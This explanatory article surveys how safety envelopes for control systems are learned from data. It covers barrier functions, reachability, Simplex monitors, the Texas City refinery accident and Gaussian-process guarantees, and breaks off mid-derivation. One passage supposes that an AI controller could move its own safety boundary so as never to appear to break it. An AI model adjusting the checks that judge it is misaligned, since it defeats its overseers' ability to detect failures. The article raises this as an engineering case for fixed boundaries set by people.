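# Risks of Learning Safety Boundaries from Data in Control Systems

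## What a safety envelope is and how one is learned from data

A safety envelope is the set of states and actions within which a controlled system may operate. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle or the pressure and temperature in a tank. An action is the controller's next command. The edge of the envelope is the safety boundary, and a system that reaches it must stop or change what it is doing. Aircraft, cars, industrial robots and power plants all operate within safety envelopes. An envelope can also limit how fast a command may change or how long the system may stay in one mode. *What Is a Safety Envelope?*, Samizo-AITL's introduction for control engineers, includes both of these limits.

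Engineers usually set the boundary by analysis. They write down the physics, decide what counts as harm, and work out how close the system may come to it. They can also learn the boundary from data, which may come from simulated runs, measurements on the machine, or recordings of skilled operators. Researchers turned to data mainly because the analysis becomes unmanageable once a system has more than a few variables, and sometimes because nobody can write down exactly what the system should avoid.

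### Failure set, safe set and safety filter

The failure set contains the states that are harmful in themselves, such as a collision or a burst tank. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), the failure set for a race car includes every state in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. Designers usually describe the set with a margin function, which is negative inside the set and positive outside it. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice.

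A system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Another example is two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The rear aircraft may be slightly more than 30 metres away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

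The safe set contains only the states from which some choice of available control actions can keep the system out of the failure set for good. It excludes some states that are not yet failures, because brakes, engines and rudders have limited force and moving things have inertia. Mathematicians call a set control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the system inside it. The safe set is the largest control invariant set that avoids failure. A particular safety controller can often protect the system in only part of the safe set, so a poor controller has a smaller region to operate in than a good one on the same machine.

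A safety filter enforces the boundary while the system runs. It checks each proposed control action and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor, which evaluates the command, and an intervention mechanism, which substitutes another. The command can come from a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

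### The braking example

Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and its strongest possible braking is a. The failure set is d < 0, meaning the vehicle has gone into the wall. Under full braking the vehicle needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The vehicle is therefore safe if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

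At 10 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it is only 6 m from the wall at that speed, it has not failed yet, but it will still hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s. At 10 m/s, every state between the wall and the 10 m line is outside both the failure set and the safe set.

The same condition can take the form of a single function,

h = d − v²/(2a),

which gives the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. To see how h changes, let u be the vehicle's acceleration, negative when it brakes. Distance shrinks at the rate v, so the rate of change of h is

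−v − vu/a.

Under full braking, u = −a, so this becomes −v + v = 0. h stays constant because the distance remaining shrinks exactly as fast as the distance the vehicle needs to stop. If the vehicle coasts instead, u = 0 and h falls by v metres every second.

This makes h a control barrier function, a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and that some control action can always keep non-negative. Formally, in every safe state, some available action must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore shrink quickly far from the boundary, slowly near it, and not at all on it. If α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant that the designer picks, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). The table shows this condition at 10 m/s with γ set to 1 per second.

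| Distance to the wall | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | coasting, but no acceleration |
| 15 m | 5 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | full braking only |

The filter picks the action within these limits that is closest to the driver's or controller's original command. For many systems, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

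*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula and shows why the obvious alternative, using the distance d itself as the barrier function, fails. The rate of change of d is −v whatever the driver does with the pedals at that instant, so the condition does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. It is also too late to brake if the vehicle reaches d = 0 with any speed left.

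### Why such formulas are hard to obtain

The wall example has two state variables and one action, and a slightly more realistic example is still manageable. Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification*, consider one car following another when both brake fully and air drag also slows them. If b is the strength of the drag, a car's stopping distance is (1/2b) ln(1 + bv²/a). The follower is safe if the gap plus the leader's stopping distance is at least the follower's stopping distance. As b approaches zero, the formula reduces to v²/(2a), the stopping distance without drag.

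*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) models a racing car that can steer and slide. The model has eight state variables, including yaw rate, sideslip and wheel angle, and its tyre forces saturate. Whether the car can stay on the track depends on all eight variables together, and on what the car does over the next several seconds.

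The standard exact tool for systems like this is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe set numerically by working backwards from the failure set. Its classical form needs a grid over all possible states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and eight need 10¹⁶. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at about four state variables, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at about five. Another family of methods searches for polynomial barrier functions, but these methods require polynomial equations of motion and also scale poorly.

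Sometimes the difficulty arises before any computation, in defining the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) mentions tailgating, which most drivers recognise and avoid but which is hard to specify as a set of states. More computing power doesn't help in such cases, because the computation needs an agreed failure set to start from.

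### Four ways to learn a boundary

**A neural control barrier function** puts a neural network in the place of the formula for h. The data are usually states drawn at random from a model of the system, and the labels come from the designer. In the method of Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, the designer specifies one region as safe and another as unsafe and leaves a gap between them. Training then penalises the network for putting a safe or an unsafe point on the wrong side, and for any point at which the barrier condition fails. (Their function also has to steer the system to a goal, which adds further terms.)

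For the vehicle, a designer might mark all states beyond the wall as unsafe, and all states more than 40 m from the wall at speeds up to 20 m/s as safe. The barrier condition then has to determine where the boundary lies between these regions. But training imposes the condition only at the sampled points. Dawson and colleagues found that it held at most states but failed slightly at a few scattered ones, and they concede that good test results do not replace rigorous verification.

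**A learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function** is based on a definition rather than on examples. The value V of a state is the smallest margin to the failure set that the system ever reaches if it starts there and acts as well as possible. The state is safe if V is not negative. In the braking example, the margin is d and the best action is full braking, so V = d − v²/(2a), which is the same function as h.

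In general V has no formula, but it satisfies an equation. At each state, either V equals the present margin, because the worst moment is now, or V stays constant along the best available path. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. The training algorithm samples states and times, measures how badly the network violates the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. The method needs no recordings of the plant or states labelled in advance. The designer's margin function and the model of the system determine which states count as safe, so an error in either causes an error in the boundary.

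Bansal and Tomlin applied it to a nine-variable collision problem with several vehicles and a ten-variable narrow passage, both of which have far too many variables to solve on a grid. Training need not take long. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports about two hours on one graphics card for a six-variable rocket landing. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation needed depends mainly on how complicated V is, and much less on the number of variables. Accuracy near the boundary is harder to achieve. Dallas and colleagues note that uniform sampling rarely produces trajectories that only just stay safe, which are the ones that locate the boundary. They calculate such trajectories and add them to the training data.

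**A statistical model of an unknown constraint** suits cases where people know the limit on some quantity but not how that quantity depends on the settings. For example, they may know how much a machine is allowed to vibrate but not how its controller settings affect the vibration. The data are measurements, often from the real machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes controller tuning that needs only a few trials on hardware. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and an error band.

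Here, each label starts as a measured number, which a rule then classifies as safe or unsafe. A cautious rule counts a setting as safe only if the worst value in the uncertainty band is within the limit. For the vehicle, test stops from 4, 6 and 8 m/s might take 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4 m. The band is wider at 10 m/s because that speed hasn't been tested, so the rule might require 12 m when 10 m would be enough. More tests narrow the band and let the envelope grow, but each test near the limit puts a real machine at some risk, unlike sampling from a simulator.

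**A classifier** learns from examples of what went wrong or of what experts did. Devonport and Arcak built one for their car-following problem. They simulated braking from different starting states, labelled each run by whether the cars collided, and trained a model to separate the two groups. They had the exact formula for the true boundary, so they could compare the learned one with it. With both 50 and 200 runs, the fit was best when the method chose each new run where the current classifier was most likely to be wrong. Their model was a Gaussian process, so this family overlaps with the statistical one, but a classifier learns from yes-or-no labels instead of measurements.

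However, a classifier can separate the examples correctly without learning a region that the vehicle can stay in. Suppose a classifier for the braking vehicle learns the rule "safe if at least 8 m away", which might fit every recorded run at low speed. The rule also labels the vehicle safe at 8 m and 10 m/s, where no action can keep it at least 8 m away. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, raise this objection to an earlier classifier of safe and unsafe regions, so they add the barrier condition to the training.

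Robey and colleagues learn from expert data, which contain no failures. They treat the states that the expert visited as safe, surround them with a thin layer of artificial points, and label that layer unsafe. In one test, the experts were people steering two drones through a video-game interface. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to a driving simulator in which the system works from camera images.

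All such methods have to invent the label "unsafe", and the choice matters a great deal. Yang and Sibai compared three ways of doing it:

- Mark the demonstrated states at the edge of the expert's territory as unsafe, as Lindemann and colleagues do.
- Simulate actions that the expert would probably not have taken, and mark the resulting states as unsafe.
- Take a controller that pursues the task with no regard for safety, and mark as unsafe the states that it would visit and the expert avoided. This is Yang and Sibai's own method.

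On a simulated quadrotor that had to avoid the ground, the edge rule led to crashes in 75% of runs and the unlikely-action rule in about 66%. Yang and Sibai's method cut this to 17%, or 9% with a slower form of training. The same kind of network trained on the true labels crashed in 1.5% of runs, so most of the method's remaining crashes come from errors in its labels, which nobody could check against the truth in a real application. The method also marked as unsafe some harmless regions that the experts had never entered. On three simpler tasks, it collided in fewer than 2% of runs.

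### Learning inside a boundary and learning the boundary

Much of what is called safe learning trains a controller but keeps the safety boundary fixed. The controller can try any speed as it practises driving towards the wall, while a filter with the fixed formula d ≥ v²/(2a) brakes whenever necessary. If the controller learns badly, the ride is slow or jerky, but the vehicle still stops in time. Hobbs and colleagues consider this separation a main advantage of safety filters because engineers can replace the controller without verifying the filter again.

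When the boundary is learned from data, a learning error becomes an error in the safety filter, and there may be no other layer to catch it. The boundary can also depend on data less visibly, as when an engineer keeps the formula but lets software estimate the value of *a* from recent stops. The boundary then moves with every new estimate.

### Permissive and conservative errors

A learned boundary can make permissive errors, which treat unsafe states as safe, and conservative errors, which treat safe states as unsafe. The true boundary for the vehicle at 10 m/s is 10 m. If the learned boundary is 8 m, the filter wrongly treats every state between 8 and 10 m as safe and brakes too late. If it is 12 m, the vehicle brakes early and loses some time. Conservative errors can still make a system useless. In Yang and Sibai's simplest task, the robot using the edge rule never collided but reached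 its goal in only about 10% of runs.

As *ConDR* (2026) points out, the standard DeepReach loss penalises deviations from the equation equally on both sides, so training does not favour harmless errors over those that class unsafe states as safe. Designers can reduce these permissive errors after training by subtracting a safety margin from the learned function, but this makes conservative errors more common. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three simulated vehicles that had to avoid one another. Without the margin, 0.8% to 2.2% of runs showed permissive errors, depending on how aggressive the filter was, and none showed conservative errors. With the margin, no test runs showed permissive errors, but 6.8% to 16% showed conservative ones.

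Critics make three objections to learning the boundary at all, which Samizo-AITL lists as common mistakes without giving an argument. The first is that the boundary in use drifts from the true one, either because the plant changed (brakes that have worn down to 4 m/s² need 12.5 m to stop where the learned boundary still allows only 10 m) or because an update moved the learned boundary. The second is that reproducibility is lost, since repeating the training or the safety check may give a different boundary or verdict. The third is that accountability is unclear, since no identifiable person or organisation clearly has the duty to explain a learned boundary and answer for its failure.

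## The engineering argument for boundaries fixed by people

The three objections come from an undated article by Shinichi Samizo, who publishes as Samizo-AITL. Samizo argues that people must decide the safety envelope of an AI-assisted controller and fix it before the system runs. The AI works inside the envelope and has no part in setting it.

A controller must not define what "safe" means for the check that judges it, because a controller that could move its own boundary would never appear to break it. Samizo also claims that AI systems, and large language models in particular, produce plausible rather than correct output, do not recognise failure, and reinterpret the limits they are given.

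In Samizo's design, detection is deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same response. The detector compares measurements with thresholds, tracks how fast they change, and checks for abnormal changes of state. A finite state machine then acts on the result. This program is always in exactly one of four modes (Normal, Warning, Safe Mode or Shutdown) and changes mode only under written conditions. For the vehicle approaching a wall, an engineer might have the system enter Warning when h, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, falls below 5 m, and start full braking when h falls to 1 m. At 10 m/s, that 1 m margin allows for a tenth of a second of delay in the electronics and brakes. If full braking were triggered at h = 0 instead, the vehicle would start braking 9 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop. A language model can still work outside this loop, analysing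 why the system crossed a limit and proposing changes to the design.

The article lists the three objections as short bullet points, with no data, examples or sources, so it is no evidence that learned boundaries fail. Samizo also sells the approach, though that doesn't make the view wrong. Samizo-AITL's *Safety Envelope Design* advertises a design review of two to three hours for 100,000 to 300,000 yen, and leaves out the details of its only example, a thermal controller.

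The argument also does not apply to every learned boundary. A neural barrier function with fixed weights always gives the same value for the same state, as a formula does, and it checks another component's commands rather than its own. The conflict of roles returns if one training process produces both the controller and the boundary, or if the boundary keeps learning from runs that the controller chose, because the controller then influences the data that determine what counts as safe.

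Conventional safety engineering gives a better reason for caution. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a process in which engineers identify a hazard, assess its risk, write down what a safeguard must do about it, and verify that the safeguard does it. Anyone who doubts a limit can trace it back to the hazard. A learned component has training examples instead of a written specification, and these are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Training also tends to give up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, which is one reason the National Academies found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. A well-run machine seldom comes close to its safety boundary, so records of normal operation contain few examples near it, where a learned boundary needs them most.

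### The Simplex architecture

Engineers faced a similar problem long before they used neural networks. A new, complicated controller may perform better than the old one, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 publication by Sha, lets engineers use the new controller anyway. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system was running. Engineers have since used it in aircraft flight control and in spacecraft.

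The architecture has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. In every control cycle, the monitor checks from the system's state whether the fallback could still recover if the untrusted controller kept control a little longer. If it could, the monitor passes on the untrusted controller's command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over until the system is well inside the boundary again.

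Engineers therefore have to work out in advance the region from which the fallback can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor switches too late if this region is too large and interrupts a controller that is doing nothing dangerous if it is too small. A weak fallback also shrinks the region. If a vehicle's fallback brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the monitor must switch with 20 m left, even though the brakes could stop the vehicle in 10 m.

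Simplex hands over control completely, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function changes each command as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues prefer a handover for machines with small computers. For some systems, nobody can guarantee that the computer will finish the filter's optimisation in time. Near the boundary, the filter's constraint can also switch on and off rapidly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators.

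*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao, Lui Sha and colleagues, 2024) applies the Simplex architecture to a controller that keeps learning on the real machine. Its safety envelope is an ellipsoid around the desired state, defined by a quadratic function that equals 1 at the edge. The monitor switches to the fallback when the function reaches a chosen value below 1. The fallback then keeps control for a set number of steps, which moves the system back towards the centre and prevents rapid switching. The fallback runs all the time so that a command is ready when the switch happens. During a takeover, its commands replace the learner's unsafe ones in the stored training data, so the learner can learn from the correction.

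Cao and colleagues tested this on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot. They designed the safety guarantee to hold at every stage of learning, even if the learner never becomes competent. But the guarantee depends on the fallback, and therefore on the physical model they used to build it.

### The safety bag

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose failure could hurt people, has a related idea called a "safety bag". Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61508 (IEC, 2000) describes it as an external monitor on an independent computer, with a different specification from the main computer's. Its only job is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either it or the safety bag must bring the system back to a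 safe one.

The safety bag needs a different specification because it is meant to catch mistakes in the main computer's specification as well as in its code, and two computers with the same specification would share its mistakes. *GURU* cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern with digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A learned boundary can lose this independence without anyone noticing. If engineers train the controller and the boundary on the same recordings, a gap in the recordings affects both.

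Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, use the safety bag to argue that engineers often solve the wrong problem when they try to prove a neural network safe. Such a proof is usually impractical for a large network, and restricting the network until a proof becomes possible removes much of the reason for using it. They recommend treating the network as a black box and making the system safe by other means. In a plant with a separate safety system, such as a nuclear reactor's trip system, a bad AI controller then causes unnecessary shutdowns rather than accidents. Their design also keeps the old control logic, and a monitor returns control to it when the AI performs badly.

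Some plants have no separate safety system, and the old control logic itself keeps them safe. Here, Winther and Fredriksen require engineers to show three things:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant enters an unsafe state.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

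Whether engineers can show the first of these depends on how fast the process changes. If a tank heats slowly, a monitor can wait until the temperature nears its limit, but a fast process may leave no time to switch. The monitor then has to check the AI's commands before they take effect. It will reject any command that cannot be shown to be safe using its own model, even if that command is better than the one the old logic would have chosen. Winther and Fredriksen concede that the monitor in this design limits how clever the AI can be.

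### Tests of a fixed boundary around a learned controller

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. A simulated drone had to fly through narrow mazes without touching the walls. Its controller was a small neural network that received 32 laser range readings, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint, and proposed an acceleration ten times a second. The network was trained to imitate a conventional controller that had access to the map.

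The researchers did not learn the boundary. A planner used the map to cover the route with overlapping cells, each an ellipsoid in position and velocity. If V is a function that equals 0 at the centre of a cell and 1 at its edge, the next state must satisfy

V(next) ≤ (1 − β)V(now) + β,

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. If V is at most 1 now, the right-hand side is at most 1 too, so the drone stays in the cell. At each instant, this condition allows an ellipse of accelerations. A proposal inside the ellipse passes unchanged. For a proposal outside it, the safety layer starts from the centre of the ellipse and takes ten steps towards the nearest permitted acceleration. Findeisen and colleagues proved that every step stays inside the ellipse, so the layer returns a permitted command even if it stops early.

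They trained networks on 10,000 examples, 20,000 examples and the full set of about 83,000, and flew each version 108 times in six mazes it had not seen. The table shows how many flights reached the goal. All the others ran out of time, and none of these flights touched a wall.

| Training examples | No layer | Layer added after training | Layer in training and flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 60 | 102 |
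| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| about 83,000 | 102 | 102 | 96 |

With the smallest training set, 30 fewer flights reached the goal when the layer was added after training. The layer prevented no collisions because there had been none without it. In one case, the layer stopped the drone. The laser readings then stayed the same, so the network kept producing the same command and the layer kept reducing it to zero. Training with the layer avoided this stall, but the overall advantage of training this way disappeared with more data. Training with the layer also made the network dependent on it. When the researchers switched the layer off, the network trained on 10,000 examples reached the goal in only 78 flights and hit a wall in six.

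The benefit was clearer in a larger test on 72 further mazes. Without the layer, the network trained on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, or 1.4%. With the layer, it never hit a wall, though fewer flights reached the goal overall. The layer also prevented every collision when the network was untrained, although no flight reached the goal. Without the layer, every flight by the untrained network hit a wall. When partly trained networks kept learning in flight, about two thirds of their proposed accelerations broke the constraint, but every acceleration the drone applied satisfied it.

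These results support the claim that a fixed boundary can contain a bad or changing controller, but such a boundary can also be cautious. Even with the full training set, the layer changed about two fifths of the proposals, many of which might not have led to a collision. The proof covers only the motion the model predicts. When the researchers added gusts of wind, some flights left their cells even though every command was permitted. The boundary also relied on an accurate map, and the drone flew only in a simulator.

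Jäger and colleagues did test on hardware, using a wheeled robot that had to follow a path. The fallback was an established path-following method, and the untrusted controller was a network trained by imitation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The worst case is what matters for a safety monitor, because a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one.

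A hard boundary can also make it harder for the controller to learn. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same corrected action. Those proposals then produce the same outcome, so the learner gets no information about which was worse. They instead apply a weighted average of the learner's action and a safe one, with more weight on the safe action as the risk rises, and tested this in simulation and on a physical cart and pole. The average gives the learner a useful signal, but Jäger and colleagues warn that such mixtures are harder to certify, because the two commands can cancel each other or hold the system at a point that neither controller was designed to reach.

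### When a fixed limit is wrong, too cautious or unobtainable

A fixed limit must hold in the worst conditions its designers allow for. If the vehicle may drive on ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. A single limit for all weather must therefore be 25 m, even on a dry road where 10 m is enough. Engineers can reduce this excess distance without learning anything from data. Jäger and colleagues calculate many recovery regions during design, each for a different range of conditions, and the monitor combines the ones that apply at the moment. Their boundary changes as the robot drives, but only in ways people have already analysed.

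This only helps with conditions that somebody foresaw. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that in open environments such as public roads, the surroundings, the hazards and even the level of acceptable risk keep changing, so the envelope must change with them. They think a Simplex-style design suits only a rather small class of systems with some added learning. They admit that engineers have "very little knowledge" of how to construct safety envelopes systematically, and suggest that machine learning could help to build and maintain them. They describe their paper as sketchy and speculative at times, and offer no experiment in which an adapting envelope did better. Their argument is still serious for systems like the eight-variable racing car or the tailgating driver, where people can't calculate the boundary or can't write down the failure set.

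Even a formula fixed by people may depend on learned components. The rule "keep at least 25 m from the vehicle ahead" does not work if a neural network fails to detect the vehicle. The National Academies give a related example of a driving system that is allowed to operate only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. People set those conditions, but if the system uses machine learning to detect whether the conditions hold, it will sometimes be wrong.

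*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposes a compromise between fixed and self-adjusting limits. Provable limits, such as a following distance that lets a car stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as physically possible, require a full understanding of the system. Stock exchanges use cruder limits called circuit breakers, which cap price movements without any model of the market but guarantee much less.

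In a dynamic safety envelope, software monitors for signs that conditions have changed, and people decide whether to revise the limits. Conditions usually change more slowly than the machine acts, so people don't have to approve each action, which would be far too slow. Manheim's example is a system that bans propaganda accounts. If the accounts' behaviour suddenly changes, the system stops, or leaves the new data out of its training until somebody has reviewed them. For the vehicle, software might detect that recent stops were longer than expected, and an engineer would then approve a lower value for the braking strength *a*. A regulator or an industry body could set the limits instead of the operator.

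Manheim calls the idea a stopgap and knew of no existing system that used it. It answers part of Samizo's objection, since a person still approves every change to the boundary. But the software has to notice the change in time, and the reviewer has to do more than click "accept".

### How the level limit eroded at Texas City

Limits set by people can also drift. On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators starting up a unit had overfilled its 170-foot distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited.

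The written procedure told operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, which corresponds to about 6.5 feet. The transmitter could measure only up to about 9 feet, and a high-level alarm went off at 72% of its range. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined computer records of the last 19 start-ups, including the one that ended in the explosion. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives these figures:

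- In 15 of the 19 start-ups, the liquid rose above the range of the transmitter, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.
- The level exceeded the high alarm point 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total. The low alarm went off nine times, for slightly more than five hours.
- Only one start-up kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits.
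- Nobody treated any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigated them.

The operators kept the level high because it swung up and down during start-up, and the furnace could be damaged if the tower ran empty. Experienced operators had learned this practice and passed it on. They knew the danger of too little liquid but not of too much. In effect, they had learned a boundary from data, and none of the earlier runs in that data had ended in an explosion. The expert demonstrations used to train some barrier functions have the same gap.

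Management did not correct these deviations. Managers could have checked the computer records, but engineers and supervisors told CSB that they were unaware of the deviations. Operators could mark steps of the procedure as "not applicable" without a hazard analysis, and the procedure described itself as a guide. Managers still certified it every year as up to date and complete.

Samizo's article also warns against this. The other common mistake it lists is treating the envelope as "reference only", so that crossing it does not stop the system. According to CSB's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown for a high level, and neither the procedure nor the safe operating limits identified a high level as a hazard. CSB investigator Kaszniak, quoted by Reliable Plant, called procedures "the least reliable safeguard" and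 said that modern control systems shut off the flow automatically.

An automatic shutdown might have worked even with the faulty instruments of that day. A second high-level alarm had failed, and the transmitter's reading fell from 97% over the morning and early afternoon to 78% shortly before the explosion, when the liquid was actually at 158 feet. But both readings were above the 72% alarm point, so a shutdown set at that point and connected to the same transmitter would have cut off the feed. It would also have interrupted most of the earlier start-ups, so the operators would have had a strong motive to bypass it unless somebody solved the problem of the swinging level.

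### What engineering judgement can establish

Engineering judgement can show which components must work for a system to be safe. In a Simplex design, an engineer can argue from the structure alone that a bad command from the learned controller cannot cause an accident, provided that the monitor, the fallback and the model behind the boundary are sound. People can check those three parts without understanding the neural network. This is a strong reason to keep a fixed boundary wherever people can calculate a good one.

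Judgement cannot show that a boundary is right. At Texas City, people had written the limit, an alarm detected violations deterministically, and managers signed the procedure every year, but the limit in use was far from the one on paper. A fixed boundary rules out drift caused by software updates, but not drift caused by worn brakes or changed working habits. Investigators can use a signature to find out whom to ask about a limit, but who should answer for its failure is harder to decide.

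Engineers have to measure how a learned boundary compares with a fixed one on the same machine, because judgement cannot settle it. Findeisen and colleagues compared a fixed boundary with no boundary, and the Texas City records describe no learned software. Whether a learned boundary drifts further than a fixed one, and whether anyone would notice the drift sooner, depends on the plant, the data and the checks in place.

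## What mathematical guarantees for learned boundaries depend on

Some learned boundaries come with a certificate, which is a proof or statistical bound showing that the boundary is safe under stated assumptions. Engineers can base a certificate on a statistical model of the machine, on test cases kept out of the training data, or on a long record without failures. The guarantee applies only if the assumptions are true, and some of them concern quantities that engineers cannot reliably measure.

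### Gaussian process regression

Suppose a vehicle starts braking 12 m from a wall. Let f(v) be the distance left after a stop from speed v. If the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s², f(v) = 12 − v²/10, and the highest safe speed is 10.95 m/s. The engineers don't know this formula, but they can run test stops and measure the distance left.

Gaussian process regression turns a few such measurements into a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is called the length scale. Let y be the list of measurements, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting, and λ the assumed variance of the measurement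 noise. Then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, in which nearby tests usually count most. With a length scale of 2 m/s, one exact measurement reduces σ by about 20% at a speed 2 m/s away and by less than 1% at 4 m/s away.

The formula for σ uses the locations the engineers tested but not the measurements y, so a surprising result does not increase the uncertainty unless someone also changes the kernel or the noise setting.

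### How SafeOpt grows a safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this model to search for a machine's best setting without trying an unsafe one. It learns which settings are safe to try, rather than which states are safe to be in. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, legged robots and deep brain stimulation. The algorithm needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe its loop:

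1. For each setting in the safe set, calculate a lower bound on f, which is μ − βσ. The number β determines how wide the band around the prediction is.
2. Add every setting that is close enough to a safe one. A new setting qualifies if the lower bound at the safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is still at or above the safety limit.
3. Find the settings in the safe set that might be the best one or might let the set grow, and test the one with the widest band.
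4. Update the model with the result and repeat.

In the braking example, L is 3 for speeds up to 15 m/s, because each extra metre per second adds at most 3 m to the stopping distance. A stop from 8 m/s leaves 5.6 m of road. If that measurement were exact, the safe set would grow to 8 + 5.6/3 = 9.87 m/s. A stop from 9.87 m/s leaves 2.26 m, which extends the set to 10.62 m/s, and the next test extends it to 10.86 m/s. The set approaches the true limit of 10.95 m/s but never passes it.

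### The bound and the norm inside it

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt is safe only if the true function stays inside the band. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

at every setting and after every test. The familiar rule that two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases is not enough. It applies to one setting at a time, and to functions drawn at random from the model. A machine has one fixed f, and the band has to contain all of it. Fiedler and colleagues use a value of β that they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

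β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

- **δ** is the chance of failure that the engineers accept. It is inside a logarithm, so a much smaller δ makes β only slightly larger.
- **R** is a limit on the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance used in the regression.
- **det(I + K/λ)** is a determinant that grows as the tests provide more information about f.
- **‖f‖** is the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel can build. It measures how complicated f is for that kernel.

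Engineers can choose δ and λ, calculate the determinant, and often find a limit on the noise. The norm is much harder. If f is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps with heights αᵢ and centres xᵢ, then

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

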